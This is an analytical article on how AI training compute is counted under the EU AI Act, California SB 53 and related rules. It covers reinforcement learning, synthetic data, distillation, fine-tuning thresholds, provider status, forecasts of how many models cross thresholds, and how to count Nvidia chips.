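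These modest amounts of computation produced large gains. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% in its strongest setting, although part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. A FLOP spent on reinforcement learning may therefore indicate more capability than a FLOP spent on pre-training, but every rule in the table counts them equally.

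The article also reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Starting from 10%, it would catch up with pre-training in about four to seven months. OpenAI released o1 at the end of 2024, so reasoning training should have caught up by the middle of 2025, yet the article, which appeared after that, still describes this as something that could happen soon. Either o1's share, which OpenAI has not published, was well below 10% or growth had already slowed. The estimates are about a year old, so reinforcement learning may well take a larger share of training compute now than any of them suggest.

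### The 20% cut-off

Erben and colleagues propose the cut-off for minor items to spare developers work that would hardly make the total more accurate. They based the 20% figure on measurement error. Averaging the hardware and architecture estimates typically leaves a discrepancy of about 18%, which they rounded up. They considered it a poor use of effort to track an item smaller than the error in the total, especially since compute thresholds are usually set a factor of ten apart.

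Leaving items out always makes a total too low, whereas measurement error can make it too high or too low. A developer who omits just under 20% of the real total could report just under 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that used nearly 1.25 × 10²⁵. In the ledger, reinforcement learning makes up 17.6% of the total under Erben and colleagues' rule. The company could certify reinforcement learning as minor and report 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the regulator asked for it specifically.

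For DeepSeek's reasoning models, whether post-training reaches the cut-off can depend on how an estimate is worded. The 20% estimate for R1's post-training is a share of the whole compute budget, which would put it right at the cut-off. The Epoch AI article's figure for R1-Zero is one-fifth of pre-training, or about 17% of the two stages combined, which would fall below the cut-off. Post-training, which did the most to give these models their reasoning ability, could therefore not be tracked in detail.

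Sometimes the cut-off works as intended. Erben and colleagues work through the training of Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Several models wrote the answers, and another graded them. They leave out both steps because the answers and grades could help train other models. They count the trained model's own processing of the pairs, along with calculations by an earlier copy of the model that are useless to anyone else. Together these come to about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, against roughly 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. The model's average score across a set of tests rose only from 58.2 to 61.2. But Erben and colleagues warn that methods that use so little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, some of them relevant to systemic risk, so they let the regulator demand a count of any item, however small.

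### Synthetic data

Training on synthetic data uses computation in three stages: training the model that generates the data, running that model to produce the data, and training the new model on it. All the rules count the last stage, since it is ordinary training. The Commission also counts the computation used to produce the data if the data is not publicly accessible. Casper and colleagues would add the computation used to train the generating model if the developer trained that model itself.

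Generating synthetic data can take substantial compute. According to Epoch AI's joint article, it took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget for phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The article describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case. The figure for the ledger's synthetic data is slightly higher, at 29% of pre-training compute.

In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft asked for the duty to track this compute to be dropped. The paper is unsigned, but Microsoft's German subsidiary lists it in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, under the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). The company sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, less than a month before the Commission issued its guidelines.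 Microsoft argues that developers rarely use all of a generated dataset in the final training mix, and that isolating the compute behind the part they use is technically infeasible.

The Commission kept the duty, but its rule avoids part of that difficulty. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, on the grounds that it needed the full batch to find those 10. This gives a larger total than counting only the 10 would, but the developer doesn't need to know which samples it kept. It needs to know only how much compute the generation took, which it can look up in its records if it used its own chips.

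The rule also creates an odd jump in the reported total. Developers do not have to count failed data-generation experiments whose results they discard. A company that uses 10²⁴ FLOP to generate data and keeps 1% of the output counts the whole amount, but it counts nothing if it discards that 1% too and treats the experiment as a failure.

Microsoft's objection is stronger when the data comes from outside the company. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a public set of training examples built with 17 models, many of them closed systems whose compute only their developers know. They add that an auditor who examines a dataset may be unable to tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Their main argument is that generating data resembles collecting a dataset more than training a model, because developers can store the data and use it to train other models. They also want the same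 rule to apply to companies that generate their own data and companies that buy it.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge a legal problem with that argument. Recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation, so the Commission could hardly have exempted all of it without contradicting the recital.

Casper and colleagues suggest using the market price of purchased data to estimate the compute used to generate it. Erben and colleagues cite a cost of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP of training. At that rate, if a seller spent $1 million on computing to generate the data, it would represent about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate is crude because the price includes the seller's profit and running a model does not cost the same per operation as training one. Still, recording nothing seems worse for an item of that size.

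The exemption for public data is easier to exploit. The Commission included it because developers may be unable to distinguish synthetic data on the internet from other public data. But the annex doesn't limit the exemption to data published by someone else. If the company in the ledger released its synthetic dataset, its total would drop from 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 8.5 × 10²⁴, below the limit, with no change to the model. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count resources the developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

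The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, used models to create entire practice environments, including tools, tasks and scoring rules. Epoch AI's article argues that existing counting rules do not neatly cover such work. The Commission's general rule probably covers it, because the environments contribute to the model's capabilities, but the Commission's detailed instructions refer only to data.

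### Teachers and reward models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The student is often trained on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than a single token. Epoch AI's article gives DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta distilled the small and medium versions of its Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

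Distillation gives a developer an obvious way to make the compute behind a model look small. In the ledger, the teacher took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the student's total under the Commission's rule. If the company never releases the teacher, that compute may not appear in any total it reports. DeepSeek-V3's developers similarly reported direct costs of under $6 million. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost was much greater, because that figure left out the cost of R1, the model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

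DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so adding all of R1's compute to V3's would count the pre-training twice. Only the additional training that turned the base model into R1 should be added to V3's total, and published estimates suggest that this training used much less compute than the pre-training.

If the ledger's teacher had three students, Casper and colleagues' rule would add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to each student's total. This is defensible when each total is used to judge one model, because every student benefits from the whole teacher. But it would badly inflate a sum across the company's models, because the teacher's compute would be counted more than once.

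The Commission leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model but counts the compute used to run it to generate private training data. Erben and colleagues make a similar distinction for a teacher that has stopped changing. If two models train each other, so that each depends on the other's current state, they would count the training of both. They leave out a finished teacher's training because nobody can say how much of it ends up in the student. A student does not become twice as capable when its teacher was trained with twice the compute, and no established formula converts the benefit into FLOP.

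That is a fair objection to adding the teacher's full compute to the student's total, but it doesn't justify counting the contribution as zero. Zero is an equally arbitrary estimate, and developers can exploit it. A regulator could instead require developers to disclose the teacher's compute separately from the student's total.

Reward models raise the same problem, probably on a smaller scale. A reward model grades attempts during reinforcement learning, and its developers may have to generate and label millions of responses to train it. According to Epoch AI's article, OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" after one of the company's systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models but doesn't mention the compute used to run them. Running them seems to count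 under the general rule, because their grades shape the final model.

### Merged models

Developers sometimes combine several trained models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into the combination. Erben and colleagues agree but specify that a shared starting point counts only once. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a base model, trains two copies further with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, and averages them. The total is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding up all the compute behind each copy would give 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because this counts the base model twice.

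Erben and colleagues use a different rule for models that become parts of a mixture-of-experts model, and would count only the largest. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the total under this rule is 10²⁵, while the Commission's wording suggests 10²⁶. They reason that such a combination mostly reuses existing abilities rather than creating new ones. They concede that a developer could hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence of this. Their two rules are hard to reconcile, because the same ten separately trained models would count as 10²⁶ FLOP if averaged but 10²⁵ if used as experts.

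The Frontier Model Forum combines the compute of a system's parts only if the parts have been trained together. If developers join separately trained models and then train the result further, all the compute counts towards one model. A chatbot and a safety filter that have never been trained together count as two models with separate totals, even if people always use them as a single product.

### Abandoned runs and tests

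Developers often train several versions of a model and release the best. The Frontier Model Forum excludes the compute used to train the others because the final model contains no information from them. Erben and colleagues regard abandoned versions as contributions to general knowledge, like earlier research by other groups, which nobody expects a developer to count.

Casper and colleagues reply that trying and rejecting versions of a model is an integral part of making a good one. They would even count operations that the final model did not strictly need, such as multiplications by zero, because the chips performed them. They argue that exempting any activity would encourage developers to shift work into it. But they admit that some cases will remain unclear. For example, basic research may feed into every later model a company builds, and they offer no formula for dividing the research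 compute among those models.

The Commission's annex excludes exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. This clearly covers the exploratory runs in the ledger, but it does not clearly cover training several full models and choosing one. Suppose a company trains five full versions with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and releases the strongest. Counting only the released version gives a total below the EU limit, while counting all five gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The annex requires developers who generate 100 samples and keep 10 to count all 100, because they needed all 100 to find those 10. By the same reasoning, all five versions would count, although the Commission does not apply this reasoning to whole models.

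People also disagree about whether to count computation used for evaluations. Casper and colleagues would generally count it, since developers use evaluation results to decide what to train next. They would exempt tests and training that serve only to reduce risks to society, so that counting doesn't give developers a reason to skimp on safety. To claim the exemption, a developer would have to show auditors that the work did not also make the model more capable.

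Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training methods meant to make a model safer, because these methods often make it more capable too, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission exempts testing, so the total leaves out red-teaming, a purely diagnostic process in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It does count training a model to refuse criminal requests, because this fine-tuning updates the model's parameters.

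## Applying a legal threshold

Once a developer has totaled a model's compute, it has to work out which laws apply. The laws set different thresholds, count different operations and cover different companies.

| Law | Amount | What counts | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Compute that directly updates the parameters | Companies that put the model on the EU market | Indicative figure in the Commission's 2025 guidelines |
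| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Cumulative training compute | Companies that put the model on the EU market | In force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original run plus the developer's fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Companies that train such a model or start to; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
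| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's definition, after amendments in 2026 | Close to California's, including the revenue test | Applies from January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Computing power used for training, with no mention of fine-tuning | Companies developing such models | Revoked in January 2025 |

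Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below all the American ones. The American texts also cover integer (whole-number) operations, while the EU Act mentions only floating-point ones, so a developer that trained a model entirely in integers could argue that its EU total was zero. This difference is mostly theoretical because large training runs use floating-point formats today.

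The two EU figures differ in legal force. Legislators wrote 10²⁵ into Article 51 of the Act, but 10²³ comes from the guidelines, which do not bind developers. The European Commission treats 10²³ as an indicator and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. A model below 10²³ is general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

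The Commission chose a threshold of 10²³ FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, the size that one of the Act's recitals associates with general-purpose models. It checked the figure against eight models of roughly that size, whose training compute only loosely tracks their parameter count. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, is the only one clearly below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, is above it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text as the largest.

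### The EU threshold in 2026

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission describes this as a power in its guidelines and as an obligation in its online FAQ. Either way, the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

The Commission appears not to have changed the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on other criteria for systemic risk down the list. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that people expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months,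 and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

Legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk uses. The amendments did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI after training, still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore the threshold (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

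### Revenue tests

Under California's SB 53, any company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model is a "frontier developer". Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer". A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control.

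Suppose a laboratory has $90 million in revenue in 2026 and belongs to a group with $2 billion. The laboratory counts as large in 2027 because the group controls it, so the group's revenue is included. If the group had only a minority stake without control, its revenue would not count, and the laboratory would fall well short of the threshold. A small company controlled by a high-revenue group therefore has more duties than an independent company with the same sales and the same model.

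The test also lags behind growth. A developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $1.5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Because the law uses calendar years, a company whose financial year does not end in December has to calculate its revenue from monthly or quarterly accounts rather than take it from its annual report.

The EU threshold has no revenue test. Revenue affects only the maximum fine for breaking the rules, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

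### Which model the total belongs to

A compute total has to be counted for a particular model, but developers usually train a model further after releasing it, release the result under a new name and repeat the process. The Commission's guidelines treat all of these versions as one model, whose lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. The lifecycle covers everything the provider later does to the model, including work after release and work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf. It does not cover small experimental runs before the large one.

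The total can therefore cross the threshold long after the launch. Suppose a provider releases a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, then adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning in the spring and another 10²⁴ in the autumn. The total is now 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, although no single stage reached the threshold.

Recital 111 makes this less certain because it defines cumulative compute as covering work "prior to deployment". A strict reading would freeze the total at 8 × 10²⁴ on the day of release. But the Commission tells providers to monitor their compute throughout the lifecycle to notice if it reaches the threshold, which makes little sense if later training does not count. The two texts could be reconciled by treating each update as a new deployment, so that all the training behind it counts as prior to deployment.

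Training compute is harder to count when a model branches into separate versions. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then trains one copy for programming and another for conversation, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each. Both copies belong to one lifecycle, which used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. But each copy was trained with only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither benefits from the other's extra training. The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which would support the lower figure if each copy is a model, but its broad definition of a model supports the higher one.

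The guidelines also leave open whether a distilled student is a later stage of its teacher or a new model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, and so defines "model" broadly. The total includes the teacher's pre-training if a provider's student belongs to the same lifecycle as its teacher, but the annex leaves out the teacher's training if the student is a new model. If the student took 10²⁴ FLOP and the teacher took 3 × 10²⁵, the provider owes the extra duties for the student only if it counts as a later stage of the teacher.

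### When to estimate and when to notify

Providers should estimate the cumulative total before they start the large pre-training run, because by then they have planned the run and reserved the chips. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, they must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The two weeks start when the model reaches the threshold or when the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first.

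The deadline for notice usually depends more on when a developer decides to do the computation than on when the computation happens. Suppose a developer finishes planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 March and begins the run on 1 April. Its notice is due by 15 March, before the run starts. Another developer plans a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, correctly sends no notice, and decides on 10 June to add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Its notice is due by 24 June, even if the running total does not pass 10²⁵ FLOP until August.

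The guidelines are less clear about estimates just below the threshold. The Commission first says a provider may have to notify if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, but its step-by-step instructions ask only whether the estimated value meets the threshold. A developer with an estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴ and an uncertainty of 30% would have to notify, or at least seriously consider it, under the first wording, but could keep monitoring under the second.

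The notice must give the amount of compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe how the provider estimated it. The rules allow the estimate to be off by 30%, so it may be less precise than two significant figures imply.

A provider can use the notice to argue that its model should not count as one with systemic risk. It has to supply evidence that the model, despite its compute, does not match the most advanced models or does not present systemic risks for some other reason. It can use test results or forecasts of them, but it cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards against a systemic risk still presents that risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

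This route matters more as the threshold gets older. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, and it takes into account how far a model's compute exceeds 10²⁵. A model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ might have been close to the leading models when legislators agreed the figure in 2023. A new model trained with that much compute is likely to be well behind today's leading models, so its provider has a better argument for an exemption. The outcome can also change later, because the provider has to notify again if the facts behind an exemption change substantially.

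The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, either because the model is as capable as the most advanced ones despite a lower compute total or because the provider failed to send a required notice. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Who becomes a provider

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator for this is whether the further training uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess the risks. If the model has no systemic risk,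 the company has to document only what it changed.

The Commission uses a share of the original model's training compute rather than a fixed amount because training on a given set of data takes compute in proportion to the number of parameters. A fixed threshold would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, together with a cost of more than $10 million. That compute threshold is 30% of the original training compute for a model at 10²⁶ operations, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3% for a model at 10²⁷.

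A threshold set as a share of the original model's training compute requires the modifier to know that figure, which developers often keep secret. If the modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a third of 10²⁵) for an original model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (a third of 10²³) for any other general-purpose model.

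Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model that was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company knows the original figure, its threshold for becoming a provider is 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is not one. If it cannot find out the figure because the original developer has not disclosed it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same work gives the company the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk.

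The modifier has a strong reason to try to estimate the original model's training compute. In this example, it only needs to show that the original took at least 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, since 5 × 10²⁴ is a third of that. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ that is accurate to within 30% is enough, because its lower end is 2.1 × 10²⁵. The guidelines do not specify how hard a company must try before it may say, or must admit, that it cannot estimate the figure.

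The fallback is harsher for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the limit is 3 × 10²⁴ for a modifier that knows this and about ninety times lower for one that does not. The second modifier could become a provider by adding 0.4% to the original training compute. The fallback is more generous than the real third if the original model is below the threshold from which the fallback is calculated. This can happen with a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk despite being below 10²⁵. If such a model took 3 × 10²⁴, a third is 10²⁴, which is less than a third of the fallback. It can also happen with a model that is general-purpose despite being below 10²³. If that model took 5 × 10²², a third is about 1.7 × 10²², or half of the fallback.

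Even when everyone knows the figures, it is unclear how the one-third threshold applies to a series of modifications, because the Commission refers to "the modification" and doesn't explain how to treat several. If three companies in turn each modify a model using 30% of its original training compute, or one company makes three such modifications, the total is 90% of the original compute, yet each modification is below the threshold.

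The other gap arises when a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP only after another company modifies it. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a second company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicator. The first company's own total is still 8 × 10²⁴. Neither company has to notify the Commission, although the indicator isn't binding and the Commission could depart from it.

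It can also be unclear who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over its parameters. The Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If the developer keeps control, the compute used for the customer's training could count towards the developer's total.

### A minimum for fine-tuning

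Executive Order 14110 applied to any model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations but did not mention fine-tuning. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) noted that a developer could stop training just below the threshold, fine-tune the model heavily on general data and claim that it had never crossed the threshold. They proposed counting fine-tuning if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several combined. This 15% threshold would determine which operations count toward the total, unlike the EU's one-third threshold, which determines who is responsible for a modified model.

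They wanted a minimum because fine-tuning is very common and most of it is tiny, typically less than 1% of the cost of pre-training. They counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face alone, too many for a regulator to follow. A run of 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million by their estimate, so only an organisation able to spend more than $15 million on fine-tuning would reach the minimum.

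Pistillo and Villalobos calculated the 15% using the Chinchilla study. In the data behind the study, a model's prediction error varied by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so they looked for a 2% improvement to be 95% sure that extra training had helped. In the study's scaling law, error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% improvement requires compute to grow by a factor of 0.98 to the power −1/0.15, or 1.144. They rounded this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

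The arithmetic is right, but the scaling law describes pre-training, and nobody measured the 14.4% on fine-tuned models. The figure also depends heavily on how large an improvement is assumed to be enough. The minimum would be about 7% for a 1% improvement and about 23% for a 3% improvement. A bigger problem is that the paper's own examples of successful fine-tuning all fall below the 15% cut-off. It plots test scores for three families of models whose fine-tuning used less than 10% of the training compute and improved results, particularly on narrow tasks. It also cites a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1%. The 15% marks the point at which more pre-training would produce a visible gain, so it is a poor guide to what fine-tuning on carefully chosen data can achieve.

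Because the proposal counts fine-tuning only above a minimum share of pre-training, a small difference in fine-tuning can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 1.3 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning would stay below 10²⁶, because the fine-tuning is 14.4% of pre-training and would not count. With 1.4 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning, the share would be 15.6% and the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos also write that the rule would make models first trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations subject to the American threshold. Such a model would need another 8.5 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning to reach it, more than five times its original training.

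California's legislators took a simpler course in SB 53. They included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by name and set no percentage.

### Counting the models above a line

A regulator needs to know how many models its threshold will catch so that it can plan its staffing. Pistillo and Villalobos, using Epoch AI's list of large models, found about 20 above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of December 2024 and none known above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also used Epoch AI's data and reported about 30 above 10²⁵ and 2 above 10²⁶ for April 2025. Some of the increase came from new models. But the list also grows when someone publishes or estimates a compute figure for an old model, so the two counts cannot show how many developers exceeded a threshold in those four months.

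Undisclosed compute lowers the count of models above a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that many models have no public compute estimate, and a model without one is left off the list whatever its size. Many existing estimates are too rough to show whether a model is above or below the threshold. If a model's estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could be off by a factor of three, the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁴, well below a threshold of 10²⁵.

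Databases can count more models than the Commission would, because they tend to list each named release, while the Commission groups everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run. For example, OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 on GPT-4o. If so, a database that lists both has two entries for what the Commission would count as one model. Similarly, a provider with a base model, a chat version and a programming version, all above the threshold, could have three entries but have to submit only one notice.

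Forecasts of how many models will exceed a threshold are uncertain. Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81. The top of each range is about three times the bottom.

The forecasters began with the total compute that the industry would use for AI, which they assumed would grow 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. The lower one has three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective. They assigned 40% of the compute to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. This implies similar numbers of models in each size band.

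Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about the share of the year's training compute that goes into the largest run. In past years that share ranged from about 15% to nearly 80%, and Kumar and Manning allowed for values from 5% to 50%. There is room for at most two models of that size if the share is 50%, and twenty if it is 5%.

Kumar and Manning make clear that even a perfect forecast would not give the number of models under regulation. Their total includes models that never reach the EU market and older ones that legislators gave more time to comply, and it leaves out companies that modify models. Writing before the Commission published its guidelines, they were unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose. The Commission has since included these generators in its indicator. Kumar and Manning also suggested that companies adding software around a model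 might become providers, which now looks unlikely because the Commission's indicator for modifiers measures training compute.

Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that a one-off increase would achieve little. If the EU raised its threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, the median forecast for the end of 2028 would fall from 165 models to 81, still more than twice as many as the existing threshold covered in April 2025. They also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. Under that rule, they forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change through 2028. The workload would be steady, but a developer could not know its duties without knowing the size of its competitors' largest run, and a model could drop out of scope without becoming any safer.

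### Whether training compute tracks capability

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI has published neither figure, so this comparison rests on outside estimates. If they are right, a compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

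The likely reason is that OpenAI moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, where each operation currently brings a larger gain, as the step from GPT-4o to o1 suggested. In their joint article, Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, whose models the thresholds cover, argue that spending o1's extra compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Raising or lowering a threshold would not help, because a FLOP of one kind of training no longer brings the same gain as a FLOP of another.

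Training compute also does not reflect how a model is used after release, when it can search the web, run code or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Ansari notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one covered inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual for each answer can replace about 99% of the training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶.

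The seriousness of this loophole depends on how many answers the developer needs. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Using 1,000 times as much compute per answer would use up the saved training compute after about 500 million answers, which a popular chatbot might produce in days. At 100 times as much, it would take 5 billion answers. A company serving the public would therefore gain little from evading a threshold this way. But someone who wanted a few thousand very good answers, for example to design a weapon or attack a network, would need little extra compute in total.

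Pistillo and Villalobos propose keeping the thresholds and adjusting the compute totals. For a distilled model, they suggest allowing for a saving of up to tenfold, so a student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could count as 2 × 10²⁵. The evidence for this factor is mixed. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. That is a factor of 2.5, which would put the same student at 5 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold. Some of their larger ratios compare a student with its teacher without showing that the two were equally capable. They acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings. A legal duty that depended on the choice between 2.5 and 10 would be easy to challenge in court.

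Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism but reply that a first screen does not have to rank models correctly. Epoch AI and its co-authors criticize thresholds too, but still see practical advantages in counting compute and expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute. Ansari calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 were both far above the threshold, a regulator would have examined each of them, so they are a poor counterexample to using thresholds as a first screen.

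This reply works better for weak models above the EU threshold than for dangerous models below it. The provider of a weak model knows that it is above the threshold and has a strong reason to ask for an exemption. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but it first has to find out about the model without a notice from the provider. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these dangerous models but would also produce many more unnecessary notices. Testing models for dangerous abilities would address the problem directly, although someone would still have to decide which models to test.

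The joint article also suggests placing duties on organisations instead of individual models. A developer could then no longer avoid those duties by moving compute from a student model to its teacher, or by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, because all the compute would count towards the same company. The regulator would need to know how much computing power the whole company has, which means adding up chips of many different kinds.

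## Converting different chips into one unit

Large companies own AI chips of several generations, often from several makers, and the newest are many times as fast as the oldest. To add them up, an analyst has to choose a common measure, such as speed or electrical power. The analyst also has to decide what counts as one chip, and Nvidia appears to have changed its definition twice since early 2025.

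### Dies, packages, boards and racks

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon and cut the disc into pieces called dies. They then join one or more dies to stacks of fast memory and seal everything together as a package, which is the part most people would recognise as a chip. An H100 package has one computing die, while packages in Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell (which includes the B200 and B300), have two.

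Packages go onto boards, and boards go into servers or racks. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's customers mostly use Blackwell in the NVL72, a rack with 72 packages and one Grace CPU for every two packages. Nvidia calls a Grace CPU and its two packages a GB200 superchip. The rack therefore holds 36 superchips, 72 packages or 144 dies. If a company announces that it has bought "1,000 GB200s", it could mean 1,000 packages or 2,000.

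The package is usually the best unit for a chip stock, because manufacturers state speed and power per package. Counting dies makes more sense for working out how much silicon a factory has to produce.

### Six million Blackwells

In an October 2025 speech, transcribed as *NVIDIA at GTC October*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwells. He compared this with 4 million GPUs (Nvidia's term for its AI chips) from Hopper, the H100's generation. Both figures exclude China. He added that each Blackwell package contains two GPUs. Epoch AI concludes that he was counting dies and that Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages. Small print on his slide, which gave two GPUs per chip, supports this.

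Nvidia's revenue also supports a count of 3 million packages rather than 6 million. The company earned about $11 billion from Blackwell in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and $111 billion from all its AI computing products in the next three quarters. Even if all of the $111 billion had come from Blackwell, 6 million packages would have sold for an average of only about $20,000 each, while Epoch AI estimates a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the most common version. With 3 million packages, the average could have been as high as $41,000. Epoch AI's model, based on revenue and prices, gives 2.54 million packages, about 15% below 3 million.

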